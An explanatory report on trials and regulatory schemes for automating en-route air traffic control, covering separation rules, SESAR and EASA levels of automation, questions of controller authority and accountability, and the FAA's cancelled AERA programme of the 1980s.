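# Trials of higher automation in air traffic control and the question of who keeps aircraft apart

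## What does an air traffic controller do, and what would change if a machine kept aircraft apart?

Air traffic control exists first to stop aircraft from colliding, and then to keep them moving in an orderly way. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the service, and *Chapter 2. General Control* of its standing order to controllers begins with this ranking. Today a human controller watches traffic on a radar display, works out which aircraft will come too close, and tells the pilots what to do. For more than thirty years, researchers in America and Europe have run simulator trials in which a computer takes over some or all of that job, to see whether the traffic stays safe and how the people cope.

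Most of these trials concern en-route traffic, meaning aircraft between the climb away from one airport and the approach to the next. In the Delft doctoral thesis *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij (2025) expects high automation to arrive there first because events unfold more slowly and predictably than near a runway.

Authorities divide airspace into sectors because nobody could watch a whole country's traffic. De Rooij worked with the Maastricht control centre, which handles flights above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. Two controllers work each sector there. The executive controller talks to the pilots and has the final say, while the coordinating controller deals with neighbouring sectors and tries to keep the executive's workload manageable. American sectors have a similar pair, a radar controller and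 a radar associate, but the FAA's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities* sets no absolute division between their jobs and makes the whole team responsible for the sector.

The pair must keep aircraft apart by at least the separation minimum. In most American en-route airspace, this is 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally, according to the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, with 3 miles allowed in some lower airspace under good radar cover. The vertical minimum is 1,000 feet up to an altitude of 41,000 feet and generally 2,000 feet above that, according to the FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification*. Aircraft need only one of these distances between them, so one airliner may pass directly over another with 1,000 feet of vertical separation.

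A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will break both separation limits at once. A loss of separation occurs when they actually do, even if they are still 4.9 miles apart. Trials often use their own definitions. *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*, by Mercer, Homola and colleagues, describes a NASA trial of August 2012 in which a loss counted only if two aircraft were within 5 nautical miles and 800 feet of each other for at least 12 consecutive seconds.

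### One conflict from start to finish

In an invented but ordinary case, one airliner is cruising north at 35,000 feet. Another is heading east at 33,000 feet, and its crew wants to climb to 37,000. The climb would take it through the first aircraft's altitude near the point where their tracks cross. If each aircraft covers 8 nautical miles a minute towards that point, the gap between them shrinks by about 11 nautical miles every minute.

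The controller will probably notice this conflict early. At Maastricht, de Rooij observed two controllers on duty for two hours each and recorded their reasoning as flowcharts. This is limited evidence, although the charts also draw on earlier task studies. Controllers find and solve most conflicts when a flight first calls in on the sector's radio frequency. They compare altitudes first, because a glance at the labels beside the radar symbols rules out many pairs. They compare directions next, since aircraft on diverging tracks will not meet. Comparing speeds takes more effort, so they do it only for pairs that might still meet after the first two checks, such as the northbound and eastbound flights.

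A controller who is unsure can select both aircraft and have the software extend their tracks to show how close they will come and when. The tool measures only horizontal distance, so the controller still has to judge the climb. If the controller has missed the conflict, an orange diamond appears in both labels four, six or eight minutes before the predicted loss of separation, depending on the setting. A flashing alarm follows two minutes before the predicted loss, when the two aircraft in the example would be about 28 miles apart.

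American controllers have similar help. The FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools* describes software that combines flight plans, forecast winds and aircraft performance to predict conflicts. Controllers can also use it to try out a change before they issue it. Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Conflict*, a reprint of the FAA's glossary entry, explains that a red alert means a predicted gap of 5 nautical miles or less, and a yellow alert means a gap of between 5 and roughly 12. The alerts don't change any flight path, so the controller has to evaluate them and act.

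A controller may choose to wait, because wind or an instruction to some other flight can resolve a distant conflict without further action. But someone has to monitor it meanwhile, and busy controllers tend to deal with a conflict at once so they can stop thinking about it. Controllers mostly reuse solutions they remember. Here the controller could turn one aircraft behind the other, or let the eastbound flight climb only to 34,000 feet for now. Controllers rarely change an aircraft's speed, because airliners at these altitudes have little room to fly faster or slower.

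*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that NATS, the British air traffic service, teaches its recruits to work so that aircraft will stay apart even if no further instruction follows. That principle favours 34,000 feet, because if the radio fails a second later, the eastbound aircraft still levels off 1,000 feet below the other and passes safely.

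The controller speaks the instruction, called a clearance, and the pilot reads it back. The FAA's *Section 4. Radio and Interphone Communications* requires the controller to make sure the read-back is correct. The controller then keeps watching the aircraft. At Maastricht, the aircraft's label shows a warning if the crew has selected the wrong altitude or the aircraft is not climbing as instructed. Once the two aircraft have passed each other, the controller clears the eastbound flight to 37,000 feet.

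### What software already does

Researchers commonly cut this job into four parts, and software has advanced much further in some than in others.

| Part of the task | In the example | Who does it today |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Showing where both aircraft are, how high and on what route | Software |
| Analysing it | Finding that the climb will bring them too close | Controller and software, both checking |
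| Deciding | Choosing 34,000 feet over a turn or a wait | Controller |
| Acting | Passing the clearance to the crew | Controller, by voice or by data link (text messages to the cockpit) |

The gap in automation is in the third row. Carvell and colleagues write that no system in operation automates controllers' decisions; the tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do. Maastricht's tools go a little further. When a controller opens the menu of altitudes or headings for a flight, the software marks those that would lead to a loss of separation within two minutes, but the controller still chooses which one to use.

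### Who may decide, who must keep watch and who answers

Moving the decision to a computer raises the question of who holds authority, responsibility and accountability. Authority is the right to decide on a manoeuvre and issue it. Responsibility is the duty to see that the aircraft stay apart. Accountability means having to answer to an employer, an inquiry or a court if they don't stay apart. In the example, the people working the sector hold all three, so there is little need to distinguish them.

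Suppose the computer has the authority to send the 34,000-foot clearance by data link without asking anyone. The rules people write would determine whether the controller still has a duty to catch a bad clearance. In the shared airspace that de Rooij studied, the computer has authority to direct some flights and the controller directs the rest, but the controller remains responsible for all of them and can take back any flight.

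NASA separated them further in the most automated part of its 2012 trial. The computer could send a solution by itself if it would delay the flight by less than 90 seconds, turn it by less than 60 degrees, and change its altitude by less than 2,200 feet and its speed by less than 50 knots. If it found no solution within those limits, it passed the conflict to the controller. The controller and the computer were jointly responsible for separation. But the controller would not be accountable for a loss of separation if the software had not detected the conflict, had not raised an alert or had not issued a last-minute avoiding turn. Mercer and colleagues do not say who would be accountable in those cases. A program cannot lose its licence or appear in court, so accountability would presumably pass to whoever built, approved or operated it.

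Pilots could also keep aircraft apart. A controller might ask the eastbound crew to stay 5 miles clear of the northbound aircraft and let them decide how. The crew would then have authority over the manoeuvre and responsibility for the gap, but only for that pair of aircraft and those few minutes. They ought to be accountable for it too, but only if the rules are clear about when the handover begins and ends.

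Formation flights already work somewhat like this. The FAA has controllers treat a formation as a single aircraft, while its pilots have responsibility for the distances inside it. Nor does another person's responsibility entitle a controller to look away. An American controller who becomes aware that an aircraft is dangerously close to another must issue a safety alert, and may not assume that whoever has responsibility for the aircraft has noticed. (Airliners also carry a collision avoidance system that tells the crew to climb or descend in an emergency, but it is a last resort and not a way of organising traffic.)

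### What happens to the person

Workload is the mental effort that a task requires. It depends on how aircraft are moving as well as how many there are. Ten flights cruising on parallel tracks can take less effort than three climbing across one another. Situation awareness is knowing what the traffic is doing, what that means and what it will do next. For example, a controller with situation awareness can look at two symbols on a screen and realise that one aircraft is about to climb through the other's altitude.

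A person is "out of the loop" when they have stopped following a process because a machine runs it. If the computer issued the 34,000-foot clearance, the controller may see both aircraft and still not know why one has levelled off, or what has to happen before it can climb again. That hardly matters unless the computer fails and the controller has to take over keeping the two aircraft apart.

If a machine found and solved conflicts, controllers' workload would fall, but they would also lose the work through which they come to know the traffic and stay in practice. De Rooij compares this trade-off to pressing down an air mattress in one place and having it rise in another, an image borrowed from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. When traffic collapsed during the COVID-19 pandemic, controllers reported that their skills were eroding, and they had to spend more time in the simulator to stay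 prepared for busy days.

### How a trial works

Analysis alone can't establish how people will fare under such an arrangement, and testing it on real flights could endanger passengers, so researchers use human-in-the-loop simulation, in which real people work simulated traffic in real time. Controllers sit at workstations that resemble their own. Other people, whom the NATS training college calls pseudo-pilots, answer on the radio and steer the simulated aircraft as instructed. The traffic follows a script, so researchers can present much the same situation under different divisions of labour.

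The 2012 NASA trial simulated five neighbouring high-altitude sectors of the Cleveland control centre, with traffic modelled on real flows. The main participants were seven FAA front-line managers, one of them recently retired. Five worked the radar positions and two supervised. Eight retired controllers assisted them or handled the surrounding airspace. Ten airline pilots operated eight flight simulators, and ten other pilots ran the remaining aircraft from stations that each controlled several. The participants worked under four successive levels of automation, with six 40-minute runs at each level. They rated their workload on a keypad every three minutes and filled in a questionnaire after each run.

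Many trials also include an off-nominal event, a failure or surprise planted by the researchers, such as the software missing a conflict or an aircraft ignoring its clearance. Mercer and colleagues describe no planted failures, so their trial is better evidence about working automation than about recovery from its failures.

De Rooij ran a much smaller experiment to test one kind of surprise. Ten Maastricht controllers looked at a still picture of flights under their control and solved the conflicts they found. The simulator then jumped forward in time and added aircraft that the controllers had never seen and could not instruct, and they had to judge whether there were any conflicts now. De Rooij meant this as the worst case for a controller who has left some flights to a machine and ignored them.

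### Why anyone wants the change

The main argument for automation is that it could increase capacity. When a sector holds too much traffic, it is usually split. But each new sector needs its own controllers, and each new boundary adds a handover, in which one controller transfers the flight, the pilots change frequency and the next controller takes on the aircraft. So splitting brings less relief each time, and none if nobody is available to staff the new sector. De Rooij attributes the interest in automation partly to a global staff shortage, along with growing traffic and environmental concerns. The NASA team started from forecasts of 25 years of growth that American airspace might be unable to absorb. The large modernisation programmes, NextGen in the United States and SESAR in Europe, have therefore planned for fewer people to handle more traffic in larger areas.

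The staffing problem arises because one person can attend to only so many aircraft. NASA took 18 aircraft in a sector as the present-day level and doubled it to 36 for the most automated condition. Eighteen aircraft make 153 possible pairs and 36 make 630, so doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might conflict. Altitude and direction rule out most of them, but a person or a machine still has to check. Radio also limits how many aircraft a controller can handle, because a controller can speak to only one crew at a time. Data link eases this limit because a computer can send several clearances at once.

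How much a machine would help depends on which flights it handles. In the 1990s, researchers proposed putting problem-free flights in a separate group. De Rooij notes that this gave controllers little relief because they already give those flights little attention. To free up much of a controller's attention, the machine has to handle flights that need instructions, including some that are in conflict.

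## How are levels of automation defined, and who has the last word at each?

Engineers and regulators use levels of automation to describe how a computer and a controller share the work of handling a conflict. At one end of the range, the computer flags the conflict and leaves the rest to the controller, while at the other it picks a solution and sends it to the crew before the controller has noticed anything. A level should make clear how much of the task the machine does and who can overrule whom.

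Europe has three main schemes for defining levels of automation in air traffic control: a detailed taxonomy for designers, a single scale for planners, and the aviation regulator's levels for artificial intelligence. All three draw on one paper from 2000, but they number and divide the levels differently, so the meaning of "level 2" depends on the scheme.

### From one scale to four

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-step scale in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the version later writers usually quote, the person gets no help at step 1. At step 4 the computer suggests one option, and at step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At step 6 the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts. At step 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

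That scale is mostly about choosing an action, which is the least automated part of the controller's job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a wider framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation, which correspond to gathering, analysing, deciding and acting in the earlier example. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A control room can therefore have highly automated conflict detection while a person still makes every decision.

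SESAR, the European modernisation programme, turned this model into a working tool. One of its projects set out to find problems with automation that could become "show-stoppers" for the programme, and to write guidelines for designers (SESAR Joint Undertaking, *Final Project Report*, 2011). The team needed a way to compare tools that did quite different things. Luca Save, who led the project, and Beatrice Feuerberg published the resulting taxonomy in 2012, with a separate scale for each of the four functions. Save's *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (2014) explains that the team developed the scales partly from theory and partly by analysing 26 automated functions on the ground and in the cockpit.

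| Function | Level 0 | Levels above 0 | Where "support" becomes "automatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Information acquisition | Manual | 5 | Nowhere on the scale |
| B. Information analysis | Working memory | 5 | Nowhere on the scale |
| C. Decision and action selection | Human decision | 6 | C4 |
| D. Action implementation | Manual action and control | 8 | D5 |

Save counts 5, 5, 6 and 8 levels on the scales, leaving out level 0, which is fully manual. With level 0 included, the scales have 6, 6, 7 and 9 levels.

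Up to D4, software may run a whole sequence of actions, but a person has to start it. From D5 upwards the software starts the sequence itself, and these levels differ in how much of it the person can watch, change or stop. For decisions, the equivalent change comes at C4, where the software chooses an action and informs the person. Below C4 it only offers options. At C2 the person can ignore them and think of something else, whereas at C3, which Save and Feuerberg called "rigid" support, the person has to pick one or ask for new ones.

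Some conflict detection tools run only when a controller tests a clearance before issuing it. Others alert the controller as soon as they find a conflict. Save ranks the automatic alert higher on the information analysis scale, although neither kind of tool changes a flight path.

The collision avoidance system on airliners shows why it helps to rate decision and action on separate scales. When it orders a climb or descent, the pilot normally disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus developed a version in which the autopilot flies it. Save puts the decision at C4 in both versions, because the system picks a single manoeuvre either way, but the action rises from D2 to D6 when the autopilot flies it. Some people outside the cockpit concluded that the pilot was no longer in the loop. Save disagrees, because the crew still has to monitor the manoeuvre, can disconnect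 the autopilot, and must talk to the controller and manage the flight afterwards.

In Save's examples, cockpit tools mostly helped carry out actions, while control-room tools mostly helped gather and analyse information. Save attributes this difference to the jobs, since flying involves a lot of physical action and controlling consists largely of monitoring, planning and communicating. Save's 26 examples are more than a decade old and can't establish a general rule.

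### The single scale in Europe's Master Plan

The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that manages the research, uses one scale in its Master Plan for air traffic management. The plan has to guide governments and investors, and four scales with a total of 28 steps would be too many for that purpose.

The 2020 edition had six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 0, automation helped people gather and analyse information. Level 1 added help with choosing actions, and level 2 added help with carrying them out, but a person still had to initiate every action. From level 3 automation could initiate some actions, and from level 4 it could initiate most. Level 5 had no human operator. The levels depended partly on whether automation covered "some", "most" or "all" tasks, so it was awkward to classify one tool on its own.

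The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025) drops the level without a human and defines the others more by what happens to each decision. It names the human role at levels 1 to 4 and links each level to the levels used by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

| Level | What automation does | What the controller does | Controller's authority | EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
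| 0. Low automation | Gathers, analyses and prepares information | Takes and implements every decision | Full | 1A |
| 1. Decision support | Shows the feasible solutions or several options | Chooses and implements, as an "enhanced decision-maker" | Full | 1B |
| 2. Resolution support | Proposes the best solution and implements it once approved | Approves it or comes up with another, as a "director" | Full | 2A |
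| 3. Conditional automation | Selects a solution and implements it | Watches and overrides where necessary, as a "supervisor" | Partial | 2B |
| 4. Confined automation | Decides and acts silently within a set scope | Steps in when automation asks, as a "safeguarder" | Limited | 3A |

The biggest change in who has the last word comes between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the controller is a director, who must approve a clearance before it goes out, so if they are busy and do nothing, no clearance is sent. At level 3 the controller is a supervisor, and doing nothing in effect accepts the computer's choice. The controller can reject a bad solution at both levels, but at level 3 they have to notice it in time.

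The supervisor also decides which tasks or situations to leave to automation, and may hand over particular aircraft instead of a kind of task. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects supervisors to override the system when they understand something about the situation that it does not take into account. For example, a controller might know from a conversation with a neighbouring sector that a flight will soon need a different route.

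At level 4, the system must detect when it is close to its limits and request supervision from the controller. Any intervention by the controller also returns it to level 3. In the definition, automation acts "silently", but in the role description the system works "under the supervision of the human". It is hard to see how a controller could supervise individual clearances that the system issues silently, so presumably the controller would watch whether the system as a whole was working properly. That leaves a problem if the system exceeds its limits without detecting it, because it would not request help.

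Save compared air traffic control with driverless metros, which usually run on isolated tracks behind platform doors. The isolation keeps out surprises the automation can't handle. Save thought functions with no human intervention would be hard to design for an "open" system such as air traffic control. Confined automation is meant to avoid this problem by limiting the situations the software handles, but no physical barrier keeps a thunderstorm or a confused crew out of a sector.

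### Why Europe is aiming for level 0 by 2030

The Master Plan's targets for European air traffic management are level 0 by 2030, level 2 by 2035, and level 4 by 2045 in certain phases of flight. Both the PDF and the web version, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, give level 0 for 2030, although it looks like a misprint because Europe already has some automation.

Even level 0 includes software that collects data, predicts flight paths and warns of conflicts, provided that people make all the decisions. The plan describes such support as already widespread in 2025, when controllers get limited help from tools that detect and resolve conflicts, and give most clearances by voice. Crews can receive simple en-route clearances by data link but cannot load them directly into the aircraft's systems. The 2030 target therefore mainly involves finishing and improving what is already there.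 Over the same period, machine learning would spread gradually and engineers would make progress on new systems designed for level 2 and above.

The five years after 2030 look much harder. The plan sets no separate date for level 1, so Europe would go from tools that inform controllers to tools that propose the best solution and carry it out after approval. The SESAR Joint Undertaking lists speech recognition, attention guidance and better prediction of flight paths among the ways to reach level 2. Most of these would help controllers understand the traffic or find a solution, but level 2 also needs software that can dependably carry out the solution a controller has approved.

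By 2045, machines would exchange most routine messages with each other, and voice would no longer be the main means of communication. Controllers could work larger areas, because their qualifications would depend more on skill with the system than on knowledge of particular sectors, and licensing rules would have to change. These are goals the partnership has set for itself, and no trial has yet shown that controllers can do the safeguarder's job for a whole career.

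### What EASA requires of the human

EASA instead uses levels to decide how much evidence a developer must provide before an AI system enters service. It set them out in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper defines authority as the ability of the person or the AI system to make decisions without the other's approval.

At level 1, the system assists a person, who makes every decision. A level 1A system gathers or analyses information, which can include predicting what will happen next. A level 1B system helps the person choose between courses of action. It may show many options, a few, or just one that the person can accept or amend.

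At Level 2A, the person and the system cooperate under what EASA calls direction. The system can carry out actions automatically, but the person must be able to check every decision and intervene in every action. EASA's example is an automatic landing in which the pilot can still decide to go around. A system that carries out decisions made by the person is also Level 2A.

At level 2B, collaboration, the system has the authority to make some decisions relatively independently, while the person monitors its work and can still intervene in every action. The two must share an understanding of the situation and be able to redistribute tasks as it changes. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that talks to the human pilot and can discuss a change of plan. This seems a demanding standard for an air traffic tool, because software that sends good clearances but can't explain them or hand over part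 of the work would probably not meet it.

Level 3 is advanced automation. At 3A, a person oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions when safety or security requires it. For example, an operator watching a fleet of drones can end one drone's flight when an alarm sounds. At 3B, nobody is involved in the operation, so nobody can override the system. The Master Plan has no equivalent of 3B.

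These levels also affect who is accountable when something goes wrong. EASA holds that the human user remains accountable throughout level 2, even when the system makes some of the decisions, and that accountability will need rethinking at level 3. In NASA's 2012 trial, by contrast, a controller would not have been accountable for a loss of separation that the software had failed to predict. The level alone does not determine who is accountable, so someone has to write a rule that does.

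EASA gives an AI system one fixed level, based on the most the system can do. Suppose a tool usually proposes solutions, but has a mode for quiet nights in which it sends them itself. EASA would classify it by the night mode, while its level on the Master Plan's scale could change during a shift. EASA tells developers to assume the higher level when in doubt. It also warns them against splitting a system into tiny functions, because a minor function that nobody needs to supervise could give the whole system too high a level.

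The level of automation and the harm a failure could cause together determine what a developer has to prove. In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would initially refuse machine learning in software needing either of the two strictest assurance levels for air traffic management, even if it was trained on labelled examples. For systems trained on unlabelled data, it would accept only the least strict level. A program that sends clearances by itself might well fall into an excluded class, although that would depend on the safety assessment of the whole system.

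### The rules in 2026

EASA's concept papers are guidance. According to its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA was already applying the first two papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular case. General rules are still in preparation.

Some of the pressure for them comes from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements affect air traffic control indirectly, through Article 108, which amended the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components.

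EASA published its response on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal in 2026 would fit the general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a briefing to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities for a September 2026 conference, still described the first notice as a proposal.

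Guidance on the most automated systems is also unfinished. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, the first to cover level 3. EASA (2026) explained that the user of a level 3 system might be in a remote location or not present at all. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. EASA accepted comments until 12 August. Europe's Master Plan has already set a goal for 2045 that corresponds to level 3A.

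In the September briefing, EASA warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It advised authorities to ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. Simulator trials are one of the few ways to answer the empirical part of that question before a system enters service.

### One conflict on three scales

The table below compares the schemes using the earlier conflict, in which the safe answer was to stop the eastbound airliner's climb temporarily at 34,000 feet. It applies the published definitions to five versions of a tool for resolving the conflict, progressing from a warning to a suggestion to a clearance that the computer sends by itself.

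| What the software does | SESAR taxonomy | Master Plan 2025 | EASA, if the tool uses machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of the conflict, and the controller finds a solution | Upper part of B, with C0 | 0 | 1A |
| Suggests 34,000 feet, and the controller speaks the clearance | C2, with a low D | Between 1 and 2 | 1B |
| Suggests 34,000 feet and sends the clearance once the controller accepts | C2, with D3 or D4 | 2 | 2A |
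| Chooses 34,000 feet and sends it while the controller watches and can intervene | C4, with D5 or D6 | 3 | 2B, or possibly 2A |
| Sends it silently and calls the controller only if the case is beyond its scope | C5 or C6, with D5 or higher | 4 | 3A |

The Master Plan rates the conflict warning as level 0, "low automation", even though its software may be very sophisticated and does most of the analysis. The SESAR taxonomy places it near the top of the analysis scale because of that work. EASA classes the same tool as 1A. EASA's 2026 briefing also describes a level 0, but defines it as AI that analyses information without direct interaction with a user and without any link to decisions. A conflict warning would not meet that definition, because its purpose is to make a controller decide something.

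A spoken suggestion doesn't fit the Master Plan's levels well, because the software proposes a single best solution, as at level 2, but the controller carries it out, as at level 1. In EASA's scheme it is 1B, which covers support for a decision even if there is just one option. If the controller presses a button and the computer sends the clearance, it is level 2 in the Master Plan. EASA's text is less clear on this case, because it puts automatic execution of a human decision at 2A, but a note also allows some automatic action at level 1. The advice to choose the higher level when in doubt points to 2A.

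The schemes differ again when the computer sends the clearance without waiting for approval. The Master Plan classes this as level 3, which its comparison table equates with EASA's 2B. But EASA also allows automatic decisions at 2A if the user can check and override every one. A developer could therefore argue that such a tool is 2A if it shows the controller each decision clearly and leaves enough time to stop it. The Master Plan would still class the tool as level 3 because the controller does not have to approve the clearance first.

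A tool that contains no machine learning has no EASA AI level. SESAR Joint Undertaking points out that conventional software can automate simple tasks to a high level. A conventional program and a neural network might send the same clearance to the same aircraft, with the same consequences if it was wrong. Both would be at level 3 in the Master Plan, but only the neural network would fall under EASA's AI scheme. EASA's existing rules for software safety would cover the conventional program. This distinction makes sense for a regulator worried about how to verify systems that learn from data, but it makes the AI level a poor measure of how much control a person has given up.

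Once a computer's clearance has reached the crew by data link, the controller can't simply cancel it. They have to send another clearance, and the aircraft may already have started to climb. "Can override" might therefore mean that the controller has 30 seconds to stop the message, or that they can try to correct the flight path afterwards. None of the level numbers captures this difficulty. The D scale at least covers how far a person can interrupt an action, but both arrangements are level 3 on the Master Plan's scale.

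### Are levels useful?

Critics have gone further and questioned whether designers should use levels at all. The researcher David Kaber started a debate about this in a human factors journal in 2018. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists several criticisms from Kaber's lead article, including that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes" and do not address the right design question. The concern also applies to air traffic control. To predict what a controller at level 3 will do with the eastbound flight, one would need to know how many other aircraft they are handling, how the screen displays the computer's decision, and whether their employer expects them to check it.

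The theory behind the four functions also has a problem, because people don't gather information, analyse it, decide and act in a neat sequence. Controllers often reuse a solution they remember, as de Rooij observed. If software takes over the analysis, the controller may lose the cue that brought the solution to mind. Jamieson and Skraaning, in their reply to Kaber, agree that models based on human information processing may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. They describe a "frustrating discrepancy" between the predictions and what happens in real life, and want research to move from artificial tasks towards the problems of real designers.

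Kaber would rather improve levels of automation than abandon them. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019), a talk, called for descriptions of how people respond at each level, to give designers more detail to work from. That makes levels depend on evidence from trials. The position is reasonable, but it means accepting that a definition alone can't predict workload, attention or recovery from a failure.

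Save argues that without levels, people tend to treat automation as all or nothing and may reject a useful tool because its most advanced version doesn't work. One example was a tool for sequencing airport arrivals. A simple version showed "G" if an aircraft needed to gain at least two minutes, or "LL" if it needed to lose at least six, and the controller decided how. A more advanced version specified the exact speed and the time to begin the descent. It should have produced a more orderly sequence, but terrain and airspace layout often made its instructions impractical. A controller who couldn't follow them exactly had to ignore the tool altogether, and the controllers preferred the simpler version.

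The taxonomy also helped the team understand conflict detection tools. Automatic alerts worked better in fairly simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending, the software predicted their paths less accurately and produced more nuisance alerts, so a tool that checked for conflicts only on request was the better compromise. These comparisons come from Save's reading of validation reports, and the article gives no figures. But they show how a designer might use levels to find out which version of a tool suits a particular airspace.

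EASA claims even less for its own levels. It describes them as a consistent reference across aviation, which helps determine what evidence a developer must supply. The developer must still study separately how a particular controller will behave when busy, so the levels do not have to predict this. The objection therefore does little to weaken this use of levels.

It is more serious for the Master Plan, which treats higher levels as milestones. Save's team found that the highest level available was not always the best, and the plan allows the system to drop to a lower level when a situation falls outside its scope. Yet a continent-wide target of level 2 by 2035 could encourage managers to install the more automated version of a tool because it counts as progress, even where controllers would work better with the simpler one.

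Researchers face the same problem when they compare trials. In the most automated part of NASA's 2012 trial, the computer sent only solutions within set limits. That part could be level 3 or level 4 in the Master Plan, depending on how closely controllers were supposed to watch the computer's clearances. A reader who knows only the level would miss both the limits and the rule on accountability, either of which could change how a controller behaves.

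## Why was the American plan of the 1980s to automate en-route control cancelled?

In the early 1980s, the FAA planned to move in stages from conflict warnings to clearances that a computer would send automatically, much as Europe's Master Plan does now. The program, AERA (originally short for Automated En Route Air Traffic Control), depended on a much larger project, the Advanced Automation System, which was to replace the computers and workstations in American control facilities. When that project collapsed in 1994, AERA was left without the machines it was supposed to run on. The contractor had not yet reached the stage that included AERA, so the collapse is poor evidence about whether controllers can supervise automation.

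Domogala's *Back To The Future*, an article for the international controllers' federation, dates AERA's final stage to the aftermath of the August 1981 strike, when President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers, and describes that stage as a way to replace them. The strike may have made automation more attractive, but the idea was older. MITRE, the non-profit company that did much of the FAA's research, wrote an operational concept in 1979, and the FAA issued its own in March 1981.

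### What the computer was to do

*The AERA Concept* (Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis, 1981) emphasized the extra fuel that aircraft burned because of altitude restrictions. Until shortly before, flights from New York to Washington had to stay at 16,000 to 17,000 feet, although the efficient altitude was 24,000 to 26,000 feet, and they burned 7 to 8 percent more fuel as a result. Such restrictions kept streams of traffic apart so that controllers did not have to coordinate flights individually, which they lacked the time to do. Yet one restricted airway in the Northeast had room for unrestricted flights, which the paper estimated would come into potential conflict with the traffic above only 1 percent of the time.

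AERA would start from the route and altitudes the crew wanted. It would estimate the aircraft's path from its type and weight and the winds, and compare that path with those of other flights over the next 10 to 30 minutes. If it found a conflict, it would look for the smallest change to the flight plan that resolved it, then send the clearance by data link or synthesised voice. It would do this for several sectors at once, so no controller would have to picture the whole flow of traffic.

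The controller would become "the manager of AERA", able to review or change the computer's work at any point. The manager would also negotiate with crews and take over complex situations that the algorithms could not handle reliably.

After reviewing earlier work, the team of experts concluded that the concept was feasible with existing equipment, that the system could be designed so that no failure would endanger an aircraft, and that the benefits were substantially larger than the costs. Engineers were still developing the algorithms for resolving conflicts, and tests in a simulator and in real traffic were still to come.

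### Three stages in six packages

By September 1983, the FAA had divided AERA into three stages and six packages. *Operational and Functional Description of the AERA Packages* (Lipps and Swedish, 1983) described how each would change the controller's work.

| Package | What the computer would add | What the controller would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | Predict flight paths and find conflicts with other aircraft or restricted airspace | Find a solution and issue the clearance |
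| 1.02 | Check for moving areas of bad weather and give reminders of planned clearances | Issue or change the planned clearance |
| 2.01 | Suggest a general type of manoeuvre | Fill in the details and test the result |
| 2.02 | Offer several complete solutions and turn the chosen one into a clearance | Choose a solution, then approve the clearance |
| 2.03 | Offer one solution and send the clearance unless vetoed | Approve the solution, then veto the clearance if necessary |
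| 3 | Solve routine problems and send the clearances | Deal with special situations |

In the earlier example of the eastbound airliner, package 1.01 would warn that the climb to 37,000 feet would lead to a conflict. Package 2.01 might suggest a different altitude, and 2.02 might list 34,000 feet among several options. AERA 3 would send the clearance without involving the controller.

If the controller does nothing after a clearance appears, package 2.02 does not send it, but package 2.03 does. Levels 2 and 3 of Europe's Master Plan differ in much the same way.

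All the later packages relied on the conflict probe in the first package. The probe would send an advisory message if the controller had time to spare and a priority message if the conflict needed prompt action. It would also let controllers test a change before issuing it, as today's American software does.

The probe's predictions would be reliable only if controllers typed in the clearances they gave. If a controller turned an aircraft by voice and did not enter the turn, the computer would keep predicting the old path until it detected the deviation. Meanwhile, it might miss a conflict or warn of one that no longer existed. The same error would be more serious in AERA 3, because the computer would act on its prediction.

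Lipps and Swedish were more cautious than the 1981 team. They warned that automating too quickly could cause problems with safety, training and controller acceptance, and wrote that full automation "may never be completely achieved". They presented the packages as a line of development and expected them to change.

### How AERA was to survive a computer failure

The FAA told Congress's advisers that AERA might let each en-route controller handle twice as many aircraft. That would make a computer failure more dangerous, because the controllers on duty might be unable to manage that much traffic by hand.

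Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis accepted that no failure, however large, should put a controller or crew in a situation beyond their capability. So that controllers would not have to take over the full traffic, the computer would continually prepare backup clearances and store them at neighbouring centres, radio sites and approach control facilities. If a centre failed, those sites would transmit the clearances to the aircraft. Traffic would then thin out until controllers could keep the remaining aircraft apart with whatever equipment still worked. Neighbouring centres could handle some of the traffic if necessary.

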